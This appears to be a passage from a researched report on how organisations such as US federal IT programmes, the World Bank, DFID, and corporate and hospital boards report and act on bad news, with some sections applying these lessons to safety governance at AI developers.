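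The researchers didn't compare these projects with similar ones that had no auditors, so they can't say whether auditing increased concealment overall. The survey in *Biased project status reports* suggests that controls usually help. Its 91 respondents, who had worked on systems for government agencies, were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important and lacking in controls. The most plausible reading is that auditors improve reporting when staff accept their questions as fair, and can make it worse when they don't.

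### Did review meetings stop troubled projects?

Better ratings help little unless someone acts on them. In January 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, began holding TechStat sessions, face-to-face meetings at which officials examined the evidence on a troubled project and decided whether to fix, halt or end it. Agencies soon had to run their own sessions.

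The results of 294 agency-led sessions appear in GAO's *Information Technology* (2013):

| Reported result | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Faster delivery | 49% |
| Improved governance | 42% |
| No result reported | 3% |
| Project terminated | 2% |
| Smaller scope | 1% |
| Duplication removed | 1% |
| Project halted | 1% |

Few sessions ended a project, but that doesn't mean they failed, since a troubled project may be worth repairing. At the four agencies that GAO examined closely, 28 of 36 sessions led to "improved governance", two to termination and two to a smaller project. "Improved governance" is hard to judge because it could mean anything from a new manager with real authority to another committee.

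Some sessions clearly changed what happened. The Department of the Interior had planned a fee-collection system for 128 sites, but after two years the contractor had installed it at only three. CIO Council's *A Year in Review* (2011), the account by the government's technology chiefs, credits a session with the recommendation to end the contract, which avoided $9.5 million in costs. A session on an electronic archive led officials to halt the next year's development funding until there was a strategic plan. GAO estimated that the archive would have overrun by at least $205 million if completed as designed.

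In other cases, the decision may have come before the session. Federal News Radio (2015) reported that many agencies used the sessions to reinforce solutions they had already developed. This is close to symbolic use, although meeting with senior officials may have helped a project manager carry out a plan that others were resisting.

The programme's success was also self-reported. OMB reported savings of almost $4 billion but gave GAO no documents to support the figure, and GAO could not confirm it. The four agencies had documents for about $22.2 million in savings.

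By May 2013, OMB had led review sessions for 30 of the 162 investments rated medium or high risk. Of the 28 with the worst ratings, 13 had not had a session led by either OMB or their agency. One of the 13, five months before HealthCare.gov opened, was the IT infrastructure of the federal office that oversaw the new insurance marketplaces, though that entry may not have included the website itself. The agencies had flagged these projects themselves, so accurate reporting did not guarantee even a meeting. Congress later made reviews of high-risk projects mandatory, but GAO found that OMB and many agencies were not conducting the required reviews, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

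### The deaf effect

OMB may not have had time to meet every project team. In other cases, a decision-maker receives the warning and has the power to act but carries on anyway, which researchers call the *deaf effect*.

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) examined why people ignore bad news. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, 60 students evaluated a negative report along with information about the person who delivered it. The messenger's credibility affected whether the students thought the report was relevant, which in turn affected whether they ignored it. In a follow-on study, participants were more likely to ignore messengers whose job did not include reporting such problems than those whose job did, such as auditors or risk managers.

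Cuellar extended this work with three laboratory experiments and a case study in a doctoral thesis, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009). Decision-makers tended to dismiss bad news as irrelevant when they did not find the messenger credible and considered the risk of failure low. They also did this more often when they overestimated their own control over the outcome and when they thought the organisation highly political.

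Some of this reasoning is sound, since unreliable warnings deserve less weight. But managers are wrong to treat the messenger's job title as evidence about the project. A junior engineer who has seen a safeguard fail knows more about that failure than a risk officer who hasn't. A manager who thinks the risk is low may also have formed that view from earlier reports that were too favourable, which can lead the manager to ignore the first honest one.

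Executives may disregard bad news even from people whose official role is to report it. Keil and Robey interviewed IT auditors, many of whom said that executives played down or ignored their findings. One had tried to quantify a problem to show how serious it was, but thought the executives hadn't believed it. Some auditors also admitted that they hesitated to deliver bad news, which is understandable if they expected this response.

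Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, proposed that decision-makers heed a risk warning more readily when they see the person giving it as a partner rather than an opponent. If so, hostile auditing in the state projects' cycle of distrust would lead managers both to hide problems and to dismiss the ones that auditors found anyway. Auditors who become friendlier run a different risk. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that people in control roles can lose their objectivity and relax their scrutiny, for example when a company rotates staff between managing projects and auditing them.

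### Escalation and near misses

Ignoring a warning can lead to *escalation of commitment*, in which managers put more resources into a project they should end or redirect. The largest of the nine state projects had cost more than $25 million over five years and was in trial use in only three of several dozen counties. The state needed a new system to meet federal reporting requirements and had found no alternative. One senior official said that failure was "simply not an option". Executives who believe this are likely to dismiss reports that the project is failing.

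Money already spent makes stopping feel like a loss, although it should not affect the choice. Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a system and needs another $20 million to finish it. A bad test result then lowers the system's expected value from $100 million to $15 million. The company should stop, because it would be paying $20 million for something worth $15 million, and the $90 million is gone either way. If the value had fallen only to $30 million, the company should finish the system, even though the whole project would lose $80 million. An outsider therefore can't conclude that past spending is swaying a company just because it continues after bad news. The outsider would also need an estimate of the remaining costs and benefits, made after the news arrived.

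Executives may also mistake good luck for evidence of safety. In a *near miss*, something goes wrong but chance prevents the harm. Dillon and Tinsley found in experiments that people judged a manager whose project narrowly escaped failure much as they judged one whose project had simply succeeded, even though the near miss was a warning sign. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that a frightening but harmless malfunction occurs in 10% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones. One such malfunction raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 53%. A manager who counts the episode as another launch without harm will leave her estimate at 10% or even lower it.

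The writer of a status report influences which lesson the reader draws. "The system recovered and no customer lost data" and "only the time of day prevented a loss of data" can both be true of the same event. If the report template covers only harm that occurred, the writer will use the first sentence.

### From IT projects to AI developers

The laboratory studies can indicate what makes people more likely to ignore warnings, but not how often they do so. A student who reads about an imaginary project has no budget, reputation or colleagues to protect. The field studies involve real stakes, but they often start with a failed project and look back for the warnings. When an executive heeds a warning, the project may not fail, so these studies tend to overstate how often executives ignore warnings. The World Bank's long record of ratings is more useful for estimating rates because it covers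 both good and bad projects.

Staff at AI developers may also be more willing to speak up than people on an average software team. In one of the reporting experiments, people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news about a defective product that could harm others. Someone who took a safety job because she fears a catastrophe has a strong reason to report a dangerous test result, even if reporting it could hurt her career.

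That willingness probably varies with the task. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in a new model is reporting on other people's work, whereas an engineer who grades a safeguard she built is reporting on her own. Park, Im and Keil's results suggest that the engineer will be slower to report a fault, especially if she thinks she can fix it before release. A developer with frank evaluators may therefore still receive overly favourable reports on its safeguards.

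Outspoken staff can't eliminate the deaf effect either, and may strengthen it if executives come to discount their warnings, as in the cheap talk model. Executives may also trust themselves to deal with trouble after a release by blocking certain requests or withdrawing the model. That confidence may be justified for a fault that users will quickly expose, but less so for one that appears only after it has done damage.

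OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer have a recognised duty to report on risk. This should help, because the experiments suggest that such a duty makes a warning harder to dismiss. But the chief executive, who makes or shares the final decision at both companies, is also likely to be the most powerful champion of the next model. In the surveys of project managers, reports tended to be more favourable when a project's sponsor also had power over careers.

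The largest difference between IT projects and AI safety is in feedback. A late or broken IT system eventually embarrasses the people who reported it as green, but a developer may release several models with a serious weakness before anyone exploits it. Each release that passes without incident will seem to support the people who said there was nothing to worry about. Near misses are therefore some of the best evidence available, if staff record how close the harm came and what prevented it.

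## Do warnings lead to corrective action at the World Bank?

The World Bank lends money to governments for projects such as power lines, farming programmes and health services. Its staff rate the projects they manage, both during the work and when it ends. A separate office, the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), checks the final ratings and reports to the bank's board, not to its managers. The bank can use decades of these ratings to estimate how often staff overlook a failing project and how often managers respond when staff identify one.

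### How the bank rates a project

During a project, the team regularly files a status report rating how likely the project is to achieve its objectives. The bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) doesn't check these reports. A project in serious trouble becomes a "problem project". The team can also flag particular risks. In 2016 about a fifth of the bank's active investment projects were problem projects. Senior managers met monthly with the operating units to discuss results, including those of problem projects.

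After a project closes, the team writes a completion report and rates the outcome on a six-point scale from "highly satisfactory" to "highly unsatisfactory". "Moderately satisfactory" is the lowest rating that counts as a success. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) then reviews the report, normally without visiting the project, and gives its own rating. IEG still does this for every completion report it receives, about 300 in fiscal year 2026, according to its *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*.

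The bank calls a gap between the team's rating and IEG's a *disconnect*. Its *net disconnect* for a group of projects is the percentage that IEG rates unsatisfactory minus the percentage that the teams rated unsatisfactory in their last status reports. If IEG rates 30 out of 100 projects unsatisfactory and the teams had rated 15 unsatisfactory, the net disconnect is 15 percentage points.

Some disconnects have causes other than optimism. A team rates the project's chance of meeting its objectives, while IEG also considers whether the objectives were relevant and whether the project used its money efficiently. Since 2006 IEG has also lowered ratings when a team lacks evidence of success, so a poor rating can mean that a project failed or that nobody collected the data to show it worked. Politics may also matter a little. Kilby and Michaelowa found that one geopolitical factor, whether a country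 held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, had some influence on IEG's ratings.

IEG examined the whole system in the World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016) and interviewed 110 managers and staff for the report. IEG had helped design the system, so it was partly judging its own work, and it accepted some of the blame for the faults it found.

### How well staff predict failure

IEG looked at its reviews of 144 investment projects that closed between fiscal years 2012 and 2014. The reviewers had noted overly optimistic status ratings in 30% of the unsuccessful projects and 8% of the successful ones. Hindsight probably widens this difference, because reviewers will more easily see the same ratings as too optimistic if they know the project failed.

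About 23% of the projects that IEG eventually rated unsatisfactory had never been flagged as problem projects. Staff had flagged the other three-quarters or so at some stage, a much better record than agencies had on the federal IT Dashboard. However, the comparison favors the bank, because the dashboard ratings came from a single month, while bank staff could flag a project at any point in its life.

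They often raised it late. Geli, Kraay and Nobakht (2014), in *Predicting World Bank project outcome ratings*, compared the teams' ratings with predictions from a simple statistical model. The World Bank gives these results:

| Source of the warning | Share of failing projects it identified |
|---|---|
| Team's rating in the first quarter of the project's life | 3% |
| Team's rating in the second quarter | 17% |
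| Statistical model using facts known early in the project | 40–46% |

The model used only characteristics that anyone could observe early on. Earlier research had shown why this might work. Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013) found that about 80% of the variation in project outcomes was between projects in the same country, and that a project's size, length and preparation effort helped explain the differences. Who managed the project also mattered a good deal.

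The model's higher detection rate may come with more false alarms, so the comparison also depends on how many sound projects each method flags. A rule that flagged 45% of all projects at random would catch about 45% of the failures and would be useless. Geli and colleagues concluded that their models performed better than the staff's ratings, and they also tested the models on projects not used to build them. The result is therefore unlikely to come only from flagging more projects or from fitting the models to past cases.

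Surprisingly, a model using a few basic facts could predict project outcomes better than people who worked on the project every week, even though the team should know those facts and much more. One explanation is that a team's early rating describes its plan, before anything has gone wrong. The model's predictions are instead based on how similar projects turned out, and they don't depend on anyone's willingness to admit trouble.

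Staff hardly ever used the milder warnings. Only 1% of the problem projects that closed between fiscal years 2009 and 2014 had ever held the bank's "potential problem project" status. One interviewee compared the system to a traffic light that goes straight from green to red. In the earlier example of reports passing through several managers, staff softened red ratings to yellow, but bank staff seem to have found yellow unappealing, perhaps because it would attract scrutiny without bringing the attention that a serious problem receives.

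Teams also seldom reported that they lacked the data to judge their own progress. They flagged weak monitoring in 18% of active projects, whereas IEG rated monitoring modest or negligible in 74% of the projects it assessed. Some optimistic ratings are therefore probably honest guesses, because a team without a baseline, or without figures on whether farmers' incomes have risen, may have no reason to think its project is failing.

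A reader who knows how biased a rating is can allow for it, as in the cheap talk model. In *Predicting project outcomes*, Blanc, Esmail and colleagues studied projects that fell from moderately satisfactory to moderately unsatisfactory at closing, which they describe as a persistent problem at the bank. They based their prediction model on teams' ratings during the project. A manager could similarly treat "moderately satisfactory" as a warning if many projects with that rating had later failed. This would work only until teams noticed and started to rate the same projects "satisfactory".

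### How often managers act

The bank tracks the share of its problem projects that have had some corrective action in the past 12 months. This fell from 81% in fiscal year 2008 to 66% by the time of IEG's 2016 study, so about a third of the projects that staff had identified as problems were going at least a year without any. The measure doesn't show whether the action was any good, and waiting may have been sensible for some of the projects that had none.

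Part of the decline comes from how hard it is to change a project. The loan agreement sets out the project's objectives, and the bank's board must approve any change to them. In some countries, the borrower's parliament or president must approve it too. In a farming project in Mozambique, more than two years passed between the review that recommended a change and its final approval. The government took over a year to make the formal request, then argued with the bank about what to change. On a project in Zambia, staff identified the problems quickly, but restructuring took almost two years, and managers gave little guidance on the issues flagged in the status reports.

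Those cases were worse than typical, but even a shorter delay matters because many projects have their main review late. Of the investment projects that closed in the three years before the study, 65% had the review around the midpoint and 27% in the third quarter of their lives. Another 95 projects had been running for more than three years without one. If a seven-year project has its review after three and a half years and the restructuring takes two more, only a year and a half remains to carry out the new plan, and most of the money may already be spent.

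Missed or late restructuring doesn't explain most failures, though. IEG found it in 22% of the unsuccessful projects in its sample and 13% of the successful ones. The other unsuccessful projects didn't need restructuring, got it in time, or had problems it couldn't fix.

Comparing the figures for detection and action shows where better reporting would help most. In the table below, managers act on 66% of flagged projects unless otherwise noted. The results are shares of all projects that end in failure.

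| | Flags by the second quarter | Flags at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff flag the project | 17% | 77% |
| Staff flag it and managers act | 11% | 51% |
| Managers act on every flag | 17% | 77% |
| Staff flag every failing project | 66% | 66% |

Early in a project, better detection would do more good than acting on every flag, as it did for the manager with 4,000 projects. Over a project's whole life, acting on every flag would do more good, because staff eventually flag most of the failures. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and the early ones are based on a narrower warning sign. The 66% is also an average for all problem projects. Managers may have acted less often on the projects that ended in failure, since those that were successfully rescued don't count as failures.

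The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, can change its projects much faster than the bank can. IFC treats such changes as business decisions that don't need board approval, so it makes them more often. This suggests that the bank responds slowly to warnings partly because many people must consent to changes, not only because managers don't want to listen.

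### What staff expect to happen

Of the 41 interviewees who discussed rewards, 31 told IEG that staff got no reward for fixing a problem project or for evaluating one honestly and well. Many thought their careers depended more on getting new projects approved. These are impressions, and people with complaints may have been more willing to discuss rewards. But a team leader decides whether to raise a flag based on what she expects to happen, even if she is mistaken.

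Some team leaders expected that flagging a problem would bring pointed questions and extra work, but no extra help solving it. A leader who expects this and thinks she can fix the problem herself has little reason to report it. Where a warning brings welcome attention or resources, teams may instead exaggerate their problems, as Homeland Security officials suspected their IT teams of doing.

Managers used the reports when dealing with individual projects. Those IEG interviewed said they were paying more attention to problem projects because senior managers regularly reviewed them, and sometimes a country director noticed an issue in a status report and started a useful discussion. But all 34 people IEG spoke to about strategic decisions, including 12 managers, said that nobody used the reports to change the direction of a whole portfolio. IEG doubted that this was entirely accurate. The answer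 is still striking, because the Bank had collected such reports for so long and a single project's team can't see a pattern of similar failures across many projects.

### Do flagged projects recover?

The bank's evaluators cite a finding by Denizer and colleagues that seems to show that flags work. Projects that staff flagged in the first half of their lives, but that were no longer problem projects in the second half, had an 83% chance of a satisfactory outcome, compared with 75% for projects that staff never flagged.

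The comparison doesn't show that flagging a project improves it, because it leaves out the flagged projects that stayed in trouble. Suppose staff flag 100 projects early and managers ignore every flag. In 60 projects the trouble passes by itself, for example because a delayed permit arrives, and 83% of these succeed. In the other 40 the trouble persists, and only 40% succeed. The 60 would do better than projects that staff never flagged, 75% of which succeed, even though the flags changed nothing. The full 100 would do worse, with about 66 successes.

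The projects without flags include both sound projects and projects whose teams overlooked or hid problems. If staff were more candid, they would flag some of the troubled projects, and the success rate of the unflagged group would rise even though no project had improved.

A better test would compare flagged projects on which managers acted quickly with equally troubled ones on which they acted slowly. The bank's internal auditors came closer to this when they found that the timing of corrective action was critical to whether a problem project could be turned around. Their finding supports early warnings, although managers may act fastest where the remedy is obvious, and those projects would be easier to save anyway.

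The auditors also found that 85% of problem projects with satisfactory monitoring ended with a satisfactory rating, compared with 45% of those with unsatisfactory monitoring. Good data may help a team find and correct problems. But IEG gives lower ratings to projects that can't prove their results, so projects with poor monitoring would be rated lower even if they achieved just as much. IEG tried to separate the two effects by using the teams' own final ratings instead. The benefit of good monitoring became smaller but was still statistically significant, so the effect is probably real but smaller than 40 percentage points.

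### When a disconnect counts against the team

There is some evidence that an independent check discourages staff from exaggerating. The bank's teams rate their own research and advice to governments, and IEG does not validate these ratings. The teams reported that 92% of this work had achieved its objectives, which IEG considers unrealistically high. They were also more likely to submit these reports late.

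IEG's checks also changed staff's goals. IEG lowered the ratings of 34% of projects between fiscal years 2012 and 2014, and the bank's managers closely followed the number of downgrades and the gap between the bank's own ratings and IEG's. To avoid a downgrade, some managers told the staff writing completion reports to choose a lower rating than the team thought was right.

A penalty for being overruled can lead a team to rate its project lower than it thinks the project deserves. Suppose a team suffers 1 unit of embarrassment if it rates its project unsatisfactory, and 4 units if it rates the project satisfactory and IEG overrules it. The team thinks the project was satisfactory and that IEG is 70% likely to agree. The expected embarrassment from a satisfactory rating is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 units, so the team does better to rate the project unsatisfactory. If being overruled caused only 2 units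 of embarrassment, the expected embarrassment would be 0.6 units, and the team would give the rating it believes is right.

The defensive rating reduces the disconnect, but the reader learns less about the project because the team is predicting IEG's opinion instead of giving its own. IEG's opinion often depends on the team's data. IEG examined a sample of 105 downgrades and found that missing or weak evidence contributed to 70% of them.

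Staff also became careful about what they wrote. One told IEG that team leaders were not fully candid in their completion reports because they feared IEG would take a line out of context. Others admitted that authors chose their evidence to support the rating or left out important problems. IT project managers in the US state study reacted to their auditors in much the same way. Explanations of what went wrong are the most useful parts of a completion report, but they are also the easiest for a reviewer to use against its author.

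The net disconnect is also a weak incentive to warn early, because it depends only on the last status report. A team can give a failing project good ratings for five years, lower them just before closing, and have no disconnect. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out, so if teams wrongly pass ten failures and wrongly fail ten successes, the net disconnect is zero. Comparing IEG's rating with the team's ratings at the project's midpoint would give staff more reason to warn while there was still time to act, but it would also penalise teams whose projects ran into trouble later.

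IEG recommended that the bank shift its attention from ratings and disconnects to what teams and managers do with the information. It wanted the bank to reward people for finding and fixing problems, and to hold meetings where staff could discuss them safely. It did not propose ending validation, and the 92% for unvalidated work suggests that ending it would have been a mistake.

### Does management follow IEG's advice?

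IEG also makes recommendations to the bank's management based on studies of many projects. Management doesn't have to accept them, but it draws up an action plan for those it agrees with, and IEG and management both report on progress each year.

For some years, that progress looked much better than it was. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report*, a news article from before the bank reformed the process in 2020, reports that IEG accused managers of failing to act on most of its advice, although more than 90% of their planned actions were rated "substantial" or higher. Managers could complete their plans without following the advice, because they wrote the plans themselves and could choose easy actions. For example, if IEG recommended better monitoring, managers could plan a workshop on monitoring and complete the plan by holding it.

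The reformed process instead asks whether the bank has moved towards the outcome that IEG wanted. The highest level of progress, a "change of direction", requires a lasting change in behaviour or new systems in use across the relevant projects. The World Bank's *Independent Evaluation Group Validation of the Management Action Record 2024* (2024) covers 77 recommendations that management had agreed to carry out:

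| IEG's assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change of direction, ready to close | 17 | 22% |
| Some progress, closed because of its age | 1 | 1% |
| Emerging evidence of progress | 24 | 31% |
| Mostly limited evidence, but with a clear plan | 27 | 35% |
| Little progress and no clear plan | 8 | 10% |

The 22% figure includes 32 recommendations that were new that year, so the oldest recommendations are a better guide to how many get carried out. Of the seven from fiscal years 2019 and 2020, four had led to a change of direction by 2024. The bank had accepted the other three but not carried them out. IEG and management agreed to close one, on the bank's systems for bringing partners together, because of its age. Management wanted to close another, on crime and violence in cities, for the same reason, even though progress had stalled. IEG objected, and the board's committee kept it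 open. The committee also extended the deadline for the third, on listening to citizens, for a second year.

A recommendation can therefore drop off the list without leading to any change, unless someone insists on keeping it there. Keeping it there may help. In 2024 the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) also refused to close a recommendation on attracting private capital, for which it had seen only early signs of change. The following year IEG reviewed 72 recommendations from 28 evaluations and listed private capital among the areas with notable advances.

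Of the 77 recommendations in 2024, there were only four that management and IEG disagreed about closing, and for two of them IEG thought management had made more progress than management claimed. This suggests management was not systematically exaggerating. However, management collects the evidence and discusses it with IEG before either side reports, and most of it is secondary, such as summaries of existing documents. The two sides may therefore sometimes agree because they have read the same incomplete account.

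Recommendations stalled most often when several departments had to cooperate and nobody was clearly in charge. IEG proposed that the bank appoint more "champions", managers responsible for carrying a recommendation through.

Surveys suggest that the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) has more influence, but the results depend heavily on whose answers are counted. In fiscal year 2025, 85% of respondents who had an opinion told IEG that they used its work when designing operations. When IEG asked a similar question in earlier surveys and counted all respondents, the average was about 32%. IEG had good reason to leave out staff who don't design projects, but leaving out everyone without an opinion may also exclude people who don't read its work.

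Some of the faults that IEG described in 2016 have lasted. In a 2025 evaluation, it found that the bank still concentrated its learning on project design and learned too little while projects were under way. In 2026 the bank is introducing a shorter process in which IEG's comments appear directly in the team's completion report. This should save staff time, but the report is still written after the project closes, too late to correct it.

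### A fixed response to low scores

The World Bank leaves managers to decide what to do about a problem project. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) had a stricter rule, a trigger in the terms used earlier. If a programme repeatedly got low scores in its annual reviews, its managers had to draw up an improvement plan or close it.

Like other triggers based on self-ratings, the rule gave teams a reason to avoid the score that set it off. Waiting for a repeated low score reduces the harm, because a team can admit to one bad year without facing closure, but it puts more pressure on the score that follows a low one. A team that rates its programme just above the threshold every year never has to write a plan, however slowly the work is going.

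DFID overhauled its project design and reporting in 2011. According to the World Bank, the tighter rules increased the pressure to comply and took staff time away from running programmes and thinking about how they were going. DFID then moved towards smaller and more frequent corrections. This evidence is about the rules as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the rule on low scores rescued failing programmes or ended them sooner. But it suggests that a trigger works better if it leads to a simple change staff can make quickly than if it leads mainly to more paperwork.

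### How AI developers differ

AI developers work much faster than the World Bank. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a correction that took two years, as in Mozambique, would span four to eight of them. By then the company would probably have replaced the model. A flag halfway through a seven-year project can still be useful, but an AI developer may have only weeks between a worrying test result and the planned release.

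Developers also have more freedom to act than the bank. They can delay a release or restrict a model's use without asking a foreign parliament to amend a loan agreement. Slow procedures excuse some of the bank's failures to respond, but they wouldn't excuse a developer that did nothing about a known fault for a year.

The bank can measure the accuracy of its staff's warnings because IEG rates every project after it ends. Nobody gives an AI model a comparable final rating, and the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that a model was safe. A developer therefore can't calculate a disconnect for its claims about catastrophic risk, but it can for narrower claims, such as a prediction that a safeguard will withstand attack for a certain time.

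Even with such ratings, a developer would have too few cases to learn much from them. IEG reviews about 300 completed projects a year, enough to establish that staff never flagged 23% of the failures. If four of a developer's models each had a serious fault, and its staff missed such faults at the same rate, there would be a 35% chance (0.77 to the fourth power) that staff had flagged all four. Executives reviewing that record would see no sign of a problem with the staff's reporting.

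## What do corporate boards do with what managers tell them?

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores warnings, but it usually learns about those warnings from the chief executive. Many directors have full-time jobs at other companies and see little beyond what managers put in the board papers or present at meetings, so a safety report reaches them, if at all, through the managers they are supposed to supervise.

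### Why a chief executive may tell an independent board less

Directors advise the chief executive, and they also monitor him, which can mean overruling him. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that the two jobs can conflict. Directors who understand the company's options give better advice, but they are also more likely to take a decision out of his hands. Their model covers a single large decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business:

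1. The company has to choose a project, represented by a number. The best number for shareholders lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and their loss is the square of the distance between it and the company's choice. The chief executive prefers a number that is lower than the best one by a fixed bias, g. He also gains b if he keeps control of the decision.
2. The chief executive knows where to look for good projects. If he tells the directors, they can find the best number. If he doesn't, and they can't find out for themselves, they can only guess 1/2.
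3. The directors decide how hard to monitor him, which sets the probability that they take over the decision. Monitoring costs them less if they are more independent, because they have less to lose by offending him. Their independence, I, runs from 0 to 1.
4. If they don't take over, they advise him and he decides. They slant their advice to offset his bias, so he learns only which of several ranges contains the best number, as in the cheap talk model.

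V is the expected squared error that remains after informed directors have advised the chief executive. Without useful advice, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Informed directors take over the decision with probability I × (V + g²). Uninformed directors take over with probability I × g², because they would have to guess and so would gain less by taking over. Sharing his information therefore raises the chief executive's chance of losing control by I × V.

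A manager who shares what he knows gains 1/12 − V from better advice. He also loses I × V × (b − V) from the extra interventions, because he loses b each time but informed directors remove the remaining error, V. He shares if the gain is at least as large as the loss.

With g = 0.1, V is about 0.031. The table assumes that b is 3 and that the directors have no other source of information.

| Independence of the board | Gain from better advice | Cost of extra interventions | Does he share? | Shareholders' expected loss |
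|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.023 | Yes | 0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.046 | Yes | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0.053 | 0.069 | No | 0.093 |
| 1.00 | 0.053 | 0.092 | No | 0.093 |

The manager stops sharing information when the board's independence exceeds about 0.57, and the shareholders' loss more than doubles. Shareholders would do best to choose a board just friendly enough that he keeps sharing. If b, the value he places on control, were below about 1.7, he would share with any board, and full independence would be best. If he valued control much more, shareholders might accept that he won't share and elect a fully independent board, provided it had a reasonable chance of getting the information itself.

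However, the chief executive in this model shares information only because he wants advice. He may well want it before entering a new market, but he is less likely to think directors can help with a failed safety test. If their advice is worthless to him, the first column of figures falls to zero, and he withholds the information from any board that might act on it. The argument for friendly boards is therefore weaker for safety problems than for strategic decisions.

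Adams and Ferreira also assume that directors can't punish a chief executive for staying silent, because they don't know what they are missing. That is less true if the board requires a particular report on a particular date, since directors would notice if it didn't arrive. Another remedy is to separate the board's advising and monitoring roles, as some European countries do with two-tier boards. The chief executive can then be candid with his advisers without also informing his monitors.

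### What directors do in meetings

Researchers can't easily observe what a chief executive leaves out, but meeting minutes show how directors respond to what he brings them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do Boards Really Do?* examines the minutes of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. An NBER digest of the study, which has the same title, lists 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. The digest gives the number of companies as nine, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's own summary gives eleven. The companies ranged in size from a few dozen employees to more than 10,000.

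| What the minutes record | Frequency |
|---|---|
| The issue was a matter of supervision | 67% of issues |
| Managers presented only one option | 99% of issues |
| Directors asked for more information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Directors took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of issues |
| Directors disagreed with the chief executive | 3.3% of issues |
| Directors did at least one of the last three things | 63% of meetings |

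The last figure is consistent with the others, although it makes the boards seem much more active. If directors did one of these things on 18% of issues and each meeting covered five issues, they would do so at least once in about 63% of meetings.

The 3.3% figure doesn't prove that the boards approved proposals without scrutiny. A chief executive who expects resistance may change or drop a proposal before the meeting, just as staff may fix a model before a strict reviewer sees it. Minutes also leave out phone calls and conversations over dinner. Directors at state-controlled companies may behave differently from those at a private technology company.

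It is more worrying that managers almost never presented alternatives. Directors who see one plan, with a report that supports it, can approve it, reject it or ask for more information. They can't easily tell whether managers considered a safer plan and rejected it as too slow. Directors asked for more information on only about one issue in twelve, so managers mostly determined what the board knew.

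### Hospital boards and the quality of care

Hospitals offer a better test of whether directors know how safe their organisation is, because outsiders measure the quality of care. In *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010), fewer than half of the board chairs surveyed in the United States rated quality as one of their top two priorities, and few reported any dedicated training in it. O'Reilly (2009) gives the number of chairs as 722 and reports that only 44% of boards put quality among the two main criteria for judging their chief executive.

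That criterion affects what managers have reason to report. If directors judge a chief executive mainly on finances, he will prepare carefully for questions about money and may leave infection rates to the medical staff.

Jha and colleagues later surveyed the chairs of English hospital boards, and 132 of 171 responded. The chairs greatly overestimated how well their hospitals performed on quality, much as American chairs did, even though English boards had more expertise in quality and spent more of their time on it. According to Becker's Hospital Review, nearly a third of English chairs said that their directors had substantial experience in quality of care, compared with 19% of American chairs. Expertise and attention evidently don't guarantee an accurate view. A chair who hears every month that infections are falling may conclude that the hospital is good, even if infections are falling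 faster at other hospitals.

Board attention to quality does seem to go with better care. HealthLeaders reported that American hospitals whose boards gave priority to quality scored better on national measures. *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) also found that board practices were strongly related to clinical quality, using survey data from the United States and England. The link between board engagement and performance was generally weaker in the English survey, though, than in the American one.

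These studies can't show that a board improves care by paying attention to it. A well-run hospital may attract directors who care about quality, and a hospital close to bankruptcy may have a board that can think only about money. In a review of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that a company's circumstances shape both who sits on its board and what the board does. They suggest reading many such studies as evidence about the combined effects of how companies choose directors and what those directors achieve. A hospital could still learn from the overestimates that directors should see its results next to those of other hospitals, because that lesson doesn't depend on cause and effect.

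### What reached the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing

Two lawsuits in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, describe in much more detail what directors heard before a disaster. In both, shareholders sued directors for failing to oversee safety. The judges were deciding whether the cases could proceed, so they had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true, though nobody had yet proved them at trial.

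Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes only ice cream, had an outbreak of listeria in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, compares what managers knew with what appears in the board's minutes:

| Date | What managers knew | What the minutes show |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Two positive laboratory reports for listeria at the Oklahoma plant | No report or discussion |
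| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests; bacteria counts far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from a state environmental agency |
| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, ten over the whole year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had also found listeria in the company's products | No discussion of listeria |
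| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall | First mention of the problem, two days after the recall began |

Troutman, a law firm, points out that managers gave the directors only favourable information about food safety. Each item might have been accurate, including the good audit result, but a director who heard about the audit and not the laboratory tests would have become more confident just as the danger was growing.

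Blue Bell's board was also very friendly. The chief executive, whose family had long run the company, also chaired the board, and many directors had spent their careers there. If friendliness were enough to make managers talk, the directors should have been well informed. One disaster can't refute an economic model, but this one fits the suspicion that managers who don't want advice about a safety problem won't tell even a friendly board about it.

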